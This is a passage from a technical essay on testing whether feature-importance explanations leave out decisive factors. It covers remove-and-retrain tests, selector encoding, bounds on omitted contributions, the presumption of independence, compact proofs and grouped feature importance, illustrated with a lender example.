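A model may fail on a photograph with grey patches because it was not trained on images with such patches, whatever they cover. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with a constant value. The existing model's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new model trained from scratch on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the first model's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the lost information.

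They therefore devised a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). For each importance method, they replaced the pixels it ranked highest in every training and test image, trained new models on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Another test of the procedure used artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately wrong ranking that put the twelve useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve useless features had been removed.

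Retraining has a drawback as a way to explain a particular decision, because it tests a different model. Suppose the lender deletes the twenty neighbourhood items and retrains. If people in the marked-down areas also carry more debt, the new model may give debt more weight and refuse the same people. The unchanged refusals would show that the lender could make the same decisions without the neighbourhood data, but not that the original model made them without it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. To explain a refusal, one should test the model that made it. Retraining suits questions about which information a task requires.

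Padi and colleagues retrained the model after each removal. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. With all thirteen features, the AUC on the larger dataset was 0.777. The last column is the gap between the two kinds of removal, divided by the standard deviation across ten random draws.

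| Features removed | AUC without the top-ranked features | AUC without random features | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 ± 0.018 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.757 ± 0.023 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 ± 0.024 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 ± 0.051 | 2.4 |

Removing the top-ranked features did more damage than removing random ones at every size, but for one or three features the gap is less than two standard deviations. A lucky random draw could do nearly as much damage, so Padi and colleagues rest their conclusion on the whole series and the larger removals. The single-feature comparison could easily be improved by removing each of the thirteen features in turn, which would take only three more retrainings than the ten random draws and leave no sampling error. Ten random draws also have a 55% chance of picking the top feature at least once.

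Beating random removal also doesn't show that a ranking is the only good one. Two rankings that don't use SHAP did about as well overall. After seven removals on the same dataset, one of them lowered the AUC to 0.586, compared with 0.632 for the SHAP ranking.

None of this shows whether the low-ranked features are safe to drop. The most useful evidence on that comes from Padi and colleagues, who removed whole themes of features. When they removed all three features that describe a student's position in the sequence and session structure, AUC fell by 0.001 on one dataset and 0.002 on the other. An explanation of how the model performs in general could leave these three out. They might still matter for some individual students, which the study did not test.

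The removals also helped find mistakes. In an earlier version of the smaller dataset, the AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.817 when a second top-ranked feature was removed. Duplicate rows had leaked the answers into features that were supposed to describe only the past, and the rise disappeared once Padi and colleagues rebuilt the data.

### Scores that improve for the wrong reason

ROAR's scores depend on the shape of what one removes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used any information about the model. Retrained models were 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a model can fill in scattered gaps but not a missing block.

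This suggests that blurring the importance map can improve a ROAR score by making the deleted pixels clump together. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result for ROAD, a variant that fills the gaps by a different method, in 78 of 81.

Song and colleagues also give an example with two features. The correct answer always equals the first feature, and the second is an unrelated coin toss. An importance method picks the first feature in some cases and the second in others, depending on which one the model relies on. When it picks the second, ROAR deletes that feature, and the retrained model can still predict the answer from the first. A rule that ignores the model and always picks the first feature gets a better score. ROAR therefore favours features that are informative about the answer,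 whether or not the original model used them.

ROAD is still used despite this. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together in image classifiers, chose it over ROAR because retraining takes too much computation, and over simple deletion because deletion produces unnatural images. ROAD replaces the missing pixels with estimates from a noisy linear formula. These are sensible reasons, but Song and colleagues' results mean that a small advantage on ROAD may reflect the shape of the groups.

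For language models, the amount removed causes a similar problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) warns that sufficiency and comprehensiveness may treat attribution methods unfairly if the methods' scores lead to the removal of different amounts of information, so it adjusts for the expected loss before comparing the methods.

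### Leaving out the factor that decides which others matter

A selection of factors can pass a keep-only test perfectly and still leave out the most important factor. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in methods that train two neural networks together. A selector receives the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor predicts the answer from those features alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and usually penalises each extra feature.

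Their example is a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

To see how the omission happens, suppose the model uses the heart scan when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when troponin is normal. It estimates the risk at 40% if that image looks bad and at 2% if it looks clear. A patient with abnormal troponin, a bad heart scan and a clear X-ray gets an estimate of 40%. With normal troponin, the estimate would have been 2%, so troponin makes a difference of 38 percentage points.

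1. The selector sees the abnormal troponin and passes on only the heart scan. For patients with normal troponin, it passes on only the X-ray.
2. During training, the predictor learns that whichever image it receives is the relevant one.
3. Given this patient's heart scan, the predictor says 40%, exactly as the full model does.
4. The explanation lists the heart scan and omits troponin, as it does for every other patient.

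The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image was selected. Jethani and colleagues prove that, when a decision branches like this and each branch uses a different set of features, the best solution under such training leaves out the features that appear only at the branching points. Retraining a model on the selected features, as in ROAR, doesn't prevent this, because the new model can also learn to infer the omitted features from the selection.

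A keep-only test on the original model might reveal the omission, depending on what replaces the removed factors. If the test replaces the real troponin value with a normal one and the missing image with a clear X-ray, the estimate falls to 2%, which reveals the omission. With an abnormal troponin value, the estimate stays at 40% and the explanation passes the test.

The remedy of Jethani and colleagues is a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. They train it on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to show or hide each feature. The pattern of visible features then carries no information about the patient, so the evaluator cannot learn a code. Suppose half of all patients have abnormal troponin, one X-ray in ten looks bad, and the results are independent. An ideal evaluator that sees only the bad heart scan would estimate

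0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%) ≈ 23%

The drop from 40% to 23% shows that the explanation is missing something. A companion method, REAL-X, trains the selector with a predictor of this kind, so the selector gains nothing from passing on a code.

The most extreme case in their experiments was L2X, a method that recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image, because the pixel's position encoded the digit. When the same selections were evaluated with EVAL-X, accuracy fell to 11.4%, little better than guessing among ten digits. The same change lowered REAL-X's accuracy from 93.8% to 86.7%.

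On three artificial datasets with a known branching feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the three jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than two of those methods did. Irrelevant features made up as much as 11% of its selections.

Accuracy under EVAL-X can also fail to reveal an omitted factor. On the first artificial dataset, L2X left out the branching feature about three-quarters of the time and still scored 68.4% accuracy under EVAL-X, compared with 68.6% for REAL-X. The AUC in the same experiment separated them more clearly, at 0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X.

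### Testing the test

A removal test may find no effect because there is none, or because the test cannot detect it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of features inside a language model, addresses this problem with sentence pairs that differ by a known cause. Each original sentence contains exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and its partner is the same sentence without that word. Deleting a positive word should make the model's reading of the sentence less positive, and the procedure should be able to trace the change. The limit of one listed word matters because a second could preserve the sentiment after the first was deleted.

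Such pairs only test whether a procedure can detect a single decisive factor. To test whether it can detect a group of small factors that are decisive together, the tester needs a case like the lender's, with twenty planted factors that jointly reverse the decision even though none of them changes it alone.

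## Bounding the combined effect of what is left out

If a lender has computed every contribution for an applicant, it can check the omitted ones by adding them up. The twenty neighbourhood items total −3.0, which more than cancels the +2.0 from income, debt and credit history. But often nobody has that total. The applicant sees only the letter, and an engineer who writes one explanation for everyone with the same income, debt and credit history doesn't know what their neighbourhoods will contribute. Both can still ask how large the missing total could be.

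### The margin rule

Let K be the score from the base value and the kept contributions, t the point where the decision changes, and R the total of the omitted contributions. The full score is K + R. The omission is safe if

|K − t| > the largest total R could plausibly reach in the direction of t

Here K is +2.0 and t is 0, so the kept factors favour approval by a margin of 2.0, and only a negative total from the omitted factors could reverse the decision. (The margin of 1.0 given earlier is for the full score, which includes the neighbourhood.) Passing this test makes the kept factors a sufficient reason if the right-hand side covers every possible total, but some exceptions remain if it covers only the likely ones.

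Suppose each neighbourhood item adds 0.15 to the score for half of applicants and subtracts 0.15 for the other half. Its contribution then has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a cap of 0.15. How far the twenty items can move the score in total depends on how their contributions vary together.

| Assumption about the twenty items | Size of their total | Chance of reversing the approval |
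|---|---|---|
| Only the cap is known | At most 3.0 | No guarantee |
| Independent | Standard deviation 0.67 | About 0.14% |
| Every pair correlates at 0.5 | Standard deviation 2.17 | About 18% |

The percentages are calculated as if the total were normally distributed. In the first row, the worst case of 3.0 exceeds the margin, so the rule does not guarantee that the omission is safe. With thirteen such items instead of twenty, the worst case would be 1.95, and the omission would be safe however the items were related.

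In the second row, a reversal needs at least seventeen of the twenty items to be negative. If the items were independent and each was as likely to be negative as positive, the exact chance of this would be 0.13%, close to the normal figure. All twenty would be negative for only one applicant in 1,048,576. The applicant in the running example is such a case, so a lender that regularly sees applicants like this should conclude that the items are not independent.

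The normal approximation is less reliable when the items are correlated. Suppose that in half of all neighbourhoods the twenty items always agree, and in the other half they are independent. Every pair still correlates at 0.5, but the chance of a reversal is 25%, because the items are all negative in half of the neighbourhoods where they agree. The approximation can also overestimate the chance of a reversal. For thirteen items with a correlation of 0.5 it gives 8%, although the cap makes a reversal impossible. The worst case is therefore worth checking first, and probabilities are worth estimating only if it fails.

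A small shared bias can also make a reversal more likely. If each item averaged −0.03 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation, the total would average −0.6. The chance of a reversal would rise from 0.14% to about 1.8%, even if the items were independent.

### Why correlation matters more as the list grows

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For a sum of two quantities,

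Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far A and B move together. If both have standard deviation s and their correlation is ρ, it equals ρs². A sum of n such quantities has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. So

variance of the total = ns² + n(n − 1)ρs² = ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the lender, ns² is 20 × 0.0225 = 0.45. With ρ = 0, the bracket equals 1, and the standard deviation is √0.45 = 0.67. With ρ = 0.5, the bracket equals 10.5, the variance is 4.725, and the standard deviation is 2.17.

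The variance of a total is the sum of 2 variances and 2 covariances when there are two items, but 20 variances and 380 covariances when there are twenty. Correlation between the items therefore matters more as the list grows. The standard deviation of the total of n items grows with √n if the items are independent, but roughly in proportion to n if they share any fixed positive correlation and n is large.

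| Omitted items | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 3.66 | 10.66 | 15.00 |

The middle columns give standard deviations and the last gives the largest possible total. A correlation of 0.05 between items has a negligible effect when there are five items. For twenty items it raises the chance of a reversal from 0.14% to about 1.6%, and for a hundred it more than doubles the standard deviation. An analyst would need data on about 1,600 applicants to tell a single correlation of 0.05 from zero, so checking the items pair by pair could easily miss the problem. A simpler check is to add up the omitted items for each past applicant and measure how much the totals vary.

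Negative correlations can't reduce the combined effect as much as positive correlations can increase it. The variance of the total can't be negative, so if every pair among twenty items has the same correlation, that correlation can't be below −1/19, or about −0.05.

### Presuming independence until someone shows a relation

Someone without past records still has to choose a value for ρ. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, argue for starting at zero. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Their rule is that, if we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we should provisionally estimate

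P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The version for quantities is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y], where E means the average. This sets the covariance of X and Y to zero. Anyone who later notices a relation between them should revise the estimate. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an almost identical statement from 2012.

Their first example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, but nobody has proved that there are no others.

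The same reasoning fails completely for consecutive numbers. It also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

A logic circuit is closer to the lender's case. It has three random yes/no inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of two intermediate gates equals 1. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a 3/8 chance of being 1, and the output a chance of 2 × (3/8) × (5/8) = 30/64, or 47%. The true chance is 25%, because the two gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would. The twenty neighbourhood items also share a source, so a lender could hardly assume they are independent.

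Revising the estimate turns out to be the hard part. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone has measured the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z, and both are 0.9. Nobody has measured X with Z, so the presumption sets that covariance to 0. Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

This is impossible, because a square can't have a negative average. If X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, they must also be correlated with each other. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. This fix works for pairs of variables. Relations among larger groups cause the same problem, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix for those that avoids an exponential increase in computation. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimation method should have, such as never contradicting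 a proof it has been given, and knew of no method with all six.

Even a perfect method would sometimes give a worse estimate after receiving more true information. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with nothing known about them, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. If we then prove that A = +1, the best estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved further from it. In the same way, adding income to an explanation that named only debt made the lender's refusal look less likely.

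### Assuming the worst about the remainder

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of small neural networks into proofs of how often the networks answer correctly. A proof can't rely on a presumption that may turn out to be false, so where an explanation left something out, they had to assume that the missing part reduced accuracy as much as it could.

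Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They could test all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. In their explanation, a network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Everything else contributes little. For example, when they set to zero the effect of a number's position on attention, average accuracy moved from 99.92% to 99.93%.

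An ordinary removal test would therefore let the explanation omit position. But that test replaces position with zero, which is harmless, and a proof has to cover harmful replacements too. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation", which means replacing the unexplained parts with whatever values make the network perform worst. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They compared 102 ways of constructing such a proof, and these four show the range.

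| Proof | Main simplification | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, in their worst order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Quadratic | Also approximate two parts of the network and bound what remains | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

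The networks are the same in every row, so the fall from 99.92% to 28.3% comes entirely from the proofs. The cubic proof looks like a good tradeoff, since it needs about four million times less computation than brute force and its result is less than five percentage points lower.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. If two parts of a network depend on the same input number, taking the worst case of each part separately lets that number have two different values at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping most of the shared number's effect into one term and taking a separate worst case only for the small remainder. Without this step, the guarantee from the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. A bound on the lender's omitted items could be too pessimistic in the same way if we assumed one value for the age of housing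 when bounding one item and another value when bounding the next.

Small remainders are a bigger problem when they are multiplied than when they are added. The networks compute attention from a product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise. In one network, multiplying the four remainders together produced differences of less than 1.85 within any row. The proofs were supposed to avoid that multiplication because of the computation it requires, so they needed a bound from the separate matrices. The best method gave 5.67, one that needed less computation gave 97, and a cruder measure of each matrix's size gave 2,732, nearly 1,500 times the true figure. By comparison, the worst case for the lender's sum was only about 4.5 times the standard deviation under independence.

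The actual errors mostly did not build up, but proving a bound requires a reason why they can't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical-case estimate of the kind Christiano and colleagues were looking for. The bounds would then be more useful but would no longer be guarantees.

### Later attempts at both

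Later proofs cover harder tasks, though still mostly in small networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes proofs for a transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock) and for a more general family of operations. More detailed explanations again led to better bounds. The method is hard to extend to larger models mainly because researchers have had to write the proofs by hand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to test explanations from any source, because a tight bound indicates an accurate explanation and a short proof indicates a simple one.

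Two results from 2026 suggest that accounting for what an explanation leaves out is still difficult. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input persists on nearby inputs. It reports a success rate of 90% when checking directly but 40% when following the effect through to the model's full vocabulary, and attributes the lower rate mainly to a cautious bound on how much the output can change. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used automated solvers to check explanations of how models close quotation marks and match brackets. The checks worked on small models, but in a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the explanation of bracket matching was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concluded that, at this scale, researchers have to build the object they want to verify.

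ARC has meanwhile adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's behaviour more accurately than by running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling*, from ARC, explains that random sampling is extremely slow at estimating how often rare catastrophic outputs occur. The lender would have a milder version of this problem. If the items were independent, a reversal would occur about once in 776 applicants, so a sample of a few hundred might contain none.

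*Formalizing the presumption of independence* proposed cumulant propagation, which follows averages, covariances and higher-order relations through a calculation step by step and sets to zero any relation it doesn't track. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this approach can beat random sampling for wide networks with random weights. The paper also conjectures that a method of this kind could match any estimation procedure, given enough information about how the network acquired its weights. If so, such a method could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

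Random weights are a favourable case, however. Training makes the parts of a network work together, which creates the kind of relations that make a presumption of independence fail. ARC's post about the result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, says that handling trained networks is essential for practical use and that this work is still in progress.

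## Correlated groups of small factors

When several inputs carry the same information, a model can spread one strong influence across all of them, so that each input's share seems too small to mention. This could happen with the lender's twenty neighbourhood items because they all describe the same place. An explanation that ranks factors one at a time may then leave out the whole group.

### How a model divides one influence among near-copies

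Suppose twenty inputs are exact copies of each other, and good predictions require a total weight of 3 on them. The model can put 3 on one copy or 0.15 on each, and its predictions will be identical. Many training methods discourage large weights by penalising the sum of their squares. This penalty is 9 for a single weight of 3 but only 20 × 0.0225 = 0.45 for twenty weights of 0.15, so training spreads the weight evenly. If the method penalises the sum of absolute sizes instead, the penalty is 3 either way, and if the inputs are only near-copies, tiny differences between them can determine which one the model uses.

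Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, studied explainable boosting machines. These models compute a separate contribution for each factor, sometimes with extra terms for pairs, and add them up. They are designed to split a signal evenly among highly correlated factors, while some similar models are designed to give the whole signal to one of them. When Bosschieter and colleagues trained an explainable boosting machine on an artificial input and an exact copy of it, each received half of the importance.

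Correlation among predictors can reverse their importance ranking. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, simulated an outcome that depended on four predictors with weights of 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2.5. They then added ten near-copies of each of the two strongest predictors. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, gave those two and all their copies much lower importance than the two weaker predictors. If the strongest predictor's weight were split evenly among its eleven versions, each would have a weight of about 0.32.

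*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one. If their contributions were +2 and −5, the net effect would be −3, but a short list of factors might show only the −5.

An uneven split can be legitimate. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) points out that if a model uses only one of two closely correlated features, an explanation can rightly credit only that one. But the split can change when the lender retrains the model. One version might put the whole −3.0 on local arrears rates, and the next might spread it over all twenty items. The top-three list would then include arrears in the first version and nothing about the neighbourhood in the second, although the group's total is −3.0 in both.

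### When one copy stands in for another

When factors are near-copies of each other, removing one and retraining can make the whole group look useless. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a factor's marginal importance, which is how much it improves predictions when used alone, from its conditional importance, which is how much it improves them when the model already has every other factor. Two near-copies can both have high marginal importance and almost no conditional importance.

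*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) showed this with three groups of ten features. The first two groups were near-copies that carried the strongest signal, and the third carried a separate, weaker signal. The table gives each group's effect on prediction error.

| Group | Increase when shuffled in the trained model | Increase when left out before retraining | Reduction when used alone |
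|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second, a near-copy of the first | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Leaving out either of the first two groups does not make the model worse after retraining, because it relies on the other group instead. Dropping both because of those two results would remove the strongest signal in the data.

Shuffling a group's values in the trained model gives higher scores, because that model uses both copies. But even these scores understate the pair. Other figures in the same experiment imply that shuffling both groups together would raise the error by about 7.9, whereas their separate scores add up to only 5.2. (Shuffling everything costs about 9.67, and keeping only the third group intact saves 1.76 of that.)

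Au and colleagues also tried building a set of groups one at a time, adding whichever improved the predictions most at each step. Over 100 repetitions, this procedure started with the first group 46 times and the second 54 times. It always added the third group next. The unchosen one of the first two groups, a near-copy of the one already included, then improved the predictions enough to meet a tiny threshold in only 15 repetitions. An explanation built this way would name one of the two strongest groups almost at random and usually omit the other.

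### Why a group can matter more than the sum of its members

Gregorutti and colleagues worked out exactly how much individual scores can understate a group's importance. They used permutation importance, which shuffles a factor's values among the cases and measures how much the model's mean squared error rises. To test a group, they shuffled its factors together, so that each case received all its values for the group from one other case. The lender's applicant would receive one other applicant's whole neighbourhood rather than a mixture of values from twenty applicants.

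Suppose the model is additive and correctly gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs. Let C be the group's summed contribution for one case before shuffling, and C′ its contribution afterwards. Shuffling changes the prediction by C′ − C, so the mean squared error rises by the average of (C − C′)². C and C′ are independent and have the same distribution, which gives

importance of the group = E[(C − C′)²] = 2 Var(C)

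The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts. A group's importance therefore equals the sum of its members' importances when their contributions are uncorrelated. It is greater than that sum when the covariances have a positive total, and smaller when the total is negative.

For the lender, suppose again that each neighbourhood item contributes +0.15 or −0.15 with equal probability, so its importance is 2 × 0.0225 = 0.045. The twenty separate importances add up to 0.9 whether or not the items are correlated. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the importance of the group is 9.45. If debt's contribution has a standard deviation of 1, its importance is 2. Measured separately, each neighbourhood item is then about 1/44 as important as debt, but the group is nearly five times as important as debt.

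Adding more correlated predictors widens the gap between the group's importance and the sum of its members' importances. In one simulation, every predictor correlated at 0.9 with the outcome and with every other predictor. The formula gives a single predictor an importance of 1.62. With sixteen predictors, the group's importance rises to 1.79, but each member's falls to 0.008, or 0.12 in total. In random forests trained on such data, the group's importance also grew as the sum of the individual importances shrank.

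The formula does not cover models in which factors interact, such as the bank that needs only one of two guarantors. Group scores also depend on what the model learned. Au and colleagues built three groups with the same influence on the outcome but different correlations among their members. In a random forest, the loosely correlated group's score was on average less than half that of the tightly correlated group, because the forest relied more on the tightly correlated features. Such a score can describe the forest accurately and still misstate the group's influence on the outcome.

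### Measuring the size of a group's total

Bosschieter and colleagues use a measure that is easier to interpret, because it is in the same units as the score. For each case, add up the contributions of the group's members and take the absolute value of the total. The group's importance is the average of this over all cases:

importance of G = average of |c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k|

Adding the contributions before taking the absolute value lets opposing contributions cancel, as they do in the score. If we took the absolute values first, we would get the sum of the individual importances and learn nothing new about the group. Analysts can choose the groups after training the model, without retraining it.

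The two measures treat shared signals differently, as the lender's twenty items show.

| How the items are related | Permutation importance: sum of members | Permutation importance: group | Average absolute total: sum of members | Average absolute total: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Always the same sign | 0.9 | 18 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Under both measures, the group becomes much more important when its members agree. Its permutation importance can exceed the sum of its members' scores, but its average absolute total cannot. Because that comparison depends on the measure, it is more useful to compare the group with the other factors in the explanation, using one measure for all of them.

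Bosschieter and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with two inputs, x and z:

- **A shared signal.** When z was a copy of x, the importance of the pair was twice that of either input.
- **Opposing signals, independent inputs.** The outcome was 1 if x was greater than z, and 0 otherwise. A high x and a high z therefore pushed in opposite directions. The pair was slightly more important than either input alone, but much less important than the two added together.
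- **Opposing signals, correlated inputs.** The outcome followed the same rule, but x and z were usually close together. Their contributions mostly cancelled, so the pair was less important than either input alone.

In a real case, the opposing signals might be age and medication. Older patients are at higher risk but tend to take more medication, which lowers the risk.

A group of features can be unsafe to omit even if its score is low. In the last artificial case, x and z completely determined the outcome, so leaving out both would leave nothing to explain it. One safeguard is to divide the group's importance by the importance of all the features together, a scale that Bosschieter and colleagues suggest. On that scale, x and z as a group would score 100%.

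Averaging over all cases can hide a group of factors that matters to only a few people, just as it can hide a single factor. An explanation of a decision about one applicant should therefore use the group's total effect for that applicant.

### Two medical examples

Bosschieter and colleagues first applied their measure to data from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents. Their model used 154 measurements to predict negative valence, a symptom of depression that covers feelings such as fear, anxiety and sadness. They sorted the measurements into nine groups, including sleep, personality and brain networks.

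The most important single feature was emotional stability, but five of the nine groups were more important than it. The top group, life events and trauma, had only five features among the twenty most important. Twelve closely related measures made up much of this group, recording whether life events were chronic, whether they were controllable, and whether their outcome was good, bad or ambiguous. A reader given only the top twenty features would have seen some from this group, but not that together they had the strongest influence.

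The 23 brain measurements are a similar case. An earlier study of the same data left them out. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest this may have been because each measurement looked unimportant. As a group, they outranked every individual feature except emotional stability.

Comparing groups with single features favours the groups. Adding pure noise to a group leaves its importance almost unchanged, but adding many weakly useful features can raise it. A comparison with random groups of the same size would show how much of the result comes from size alone. The order of the groups is also uncertain. Two permutation-based rankings had the same top two groups, but they put neuropsychological tests fifth and seventh, whereas the new measure put them third.

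The second study used records of 105,336 hip replacements in Pennsylvania to predict death within 90 days, which occurred in 0.3% of cases. Its data on patients' communities included the share of people living alone, household income, education, internet access and how easy it was to get around on foot. Each of these factors was weak on its own, but together they were about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined.

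This result shows that an explanation of this model based on its strongest single features could miss its largest influence. It does not show that race matters one-eighth as much as community for a patient's survival. The data did not include patients' own incomes, so the community figures may partly stand in for them. Race also correlates with where people live, and the model may have assigned some of the signal shared by the two to the community factors.

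### Why three groups were nearly enough

When Bosschieter and colleagues retrained the depression model on only the top three groups, it was almost as accurate as with all nine, even though each of the other six had substantial importance in the full model. Their explanation is that the other six are correlated with the top three, so they add little new information.

For example, a model might compute 0.5A + 0.5B, where A and B are nearly identical. B supplies half of the prediction, but a model retrained without B can use 1.0A and predict just as well.

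A clinic could reasonably collect data on only three groups, but that would not justify leaving the other six out of an explanation of the nine-group model's predictions. A teenager's sleep may be much worse than expected from their life events, and the full model could give that teenager a different prediction because of it.

### Forming the groups

The simplest way to form groups is to use knowledge of the subject, as the depression study did. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring, where counts of late payments of different durations belong together. Such groups are easy to name and explain, but this method can miss correlations across groups, such as one between sleep and trauma.

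Clustering instead uses the data to group factors that are strongly related. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) cluster factors with a measure that can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. Clustering can find unexpected groups. But if debt is high in the marked-down neighbourhoods, it might group debt with the age of the housing, and an applicant would find the combined item hard to understand.

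A third option is to group factors that have a common cause. The applicant's address determines all twenty neighbourhood items, so moving house could change all of them at once. Debt would stay in a separate group even if it correlated with them. Grouping by cause suits a refusal letter because the group corresponds to a fact about the applicant, but the lender has to know where its data came from.

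In an additive model, a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, which is −3.0 for the neighbourhood. When factors interact, there are several ways to divide the credit. One is to add up the members' ordinary Shapley values. Another is to treat each group as a single factor and compute Shapley values for the groups. Owen values also divide each group's credit among its members, by averaging over only those orders in which the members of a group enter one after another.

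Chen and colleagues use late payments to show why the choice matters. A lender can record the number of short delays and the number of long delays, or it can record the total number of delays and the number of long ones. The two versions contain the same information. In their example, a borrower has 40 long delays and no short ones, and there is one other input. The long delays alone push the model's output from almost 0 to almost 1, and so does the other input alone. Working through the formulas gives these shares of the output:

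| Method | What the lender records | First late-payment count | Second late-payment count | Late payments in total | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Short delays, long delays | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley | All delays, long delays | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen | Short delays, long delays | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen | All delays, long delays | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

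Changing how the lender records the same late payments raises their share from one-half to two-thirds with ordinary Shapley values, but leaves it at one-half with Owen values. Treating the late payments as a single factor also gives one-half, but *Dimensions of Power* (2026) notes that such methods do not show how much each member of the group contributed.

Au and colleagues show that the members' Shapley values add up to the value the group would get as a single factor, unless interactions among three or more factors cross the group's boundary. The late-payment example has such an interaction. Treating groups as single factors also reduces computation. An exact calculation for the lender's 23 separate factors involves about 8.4 million subsets, whereas one for income, debt, credit history and the neighbourhood involves only 16.

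### Are groupings arbitrary and too numerous to test?

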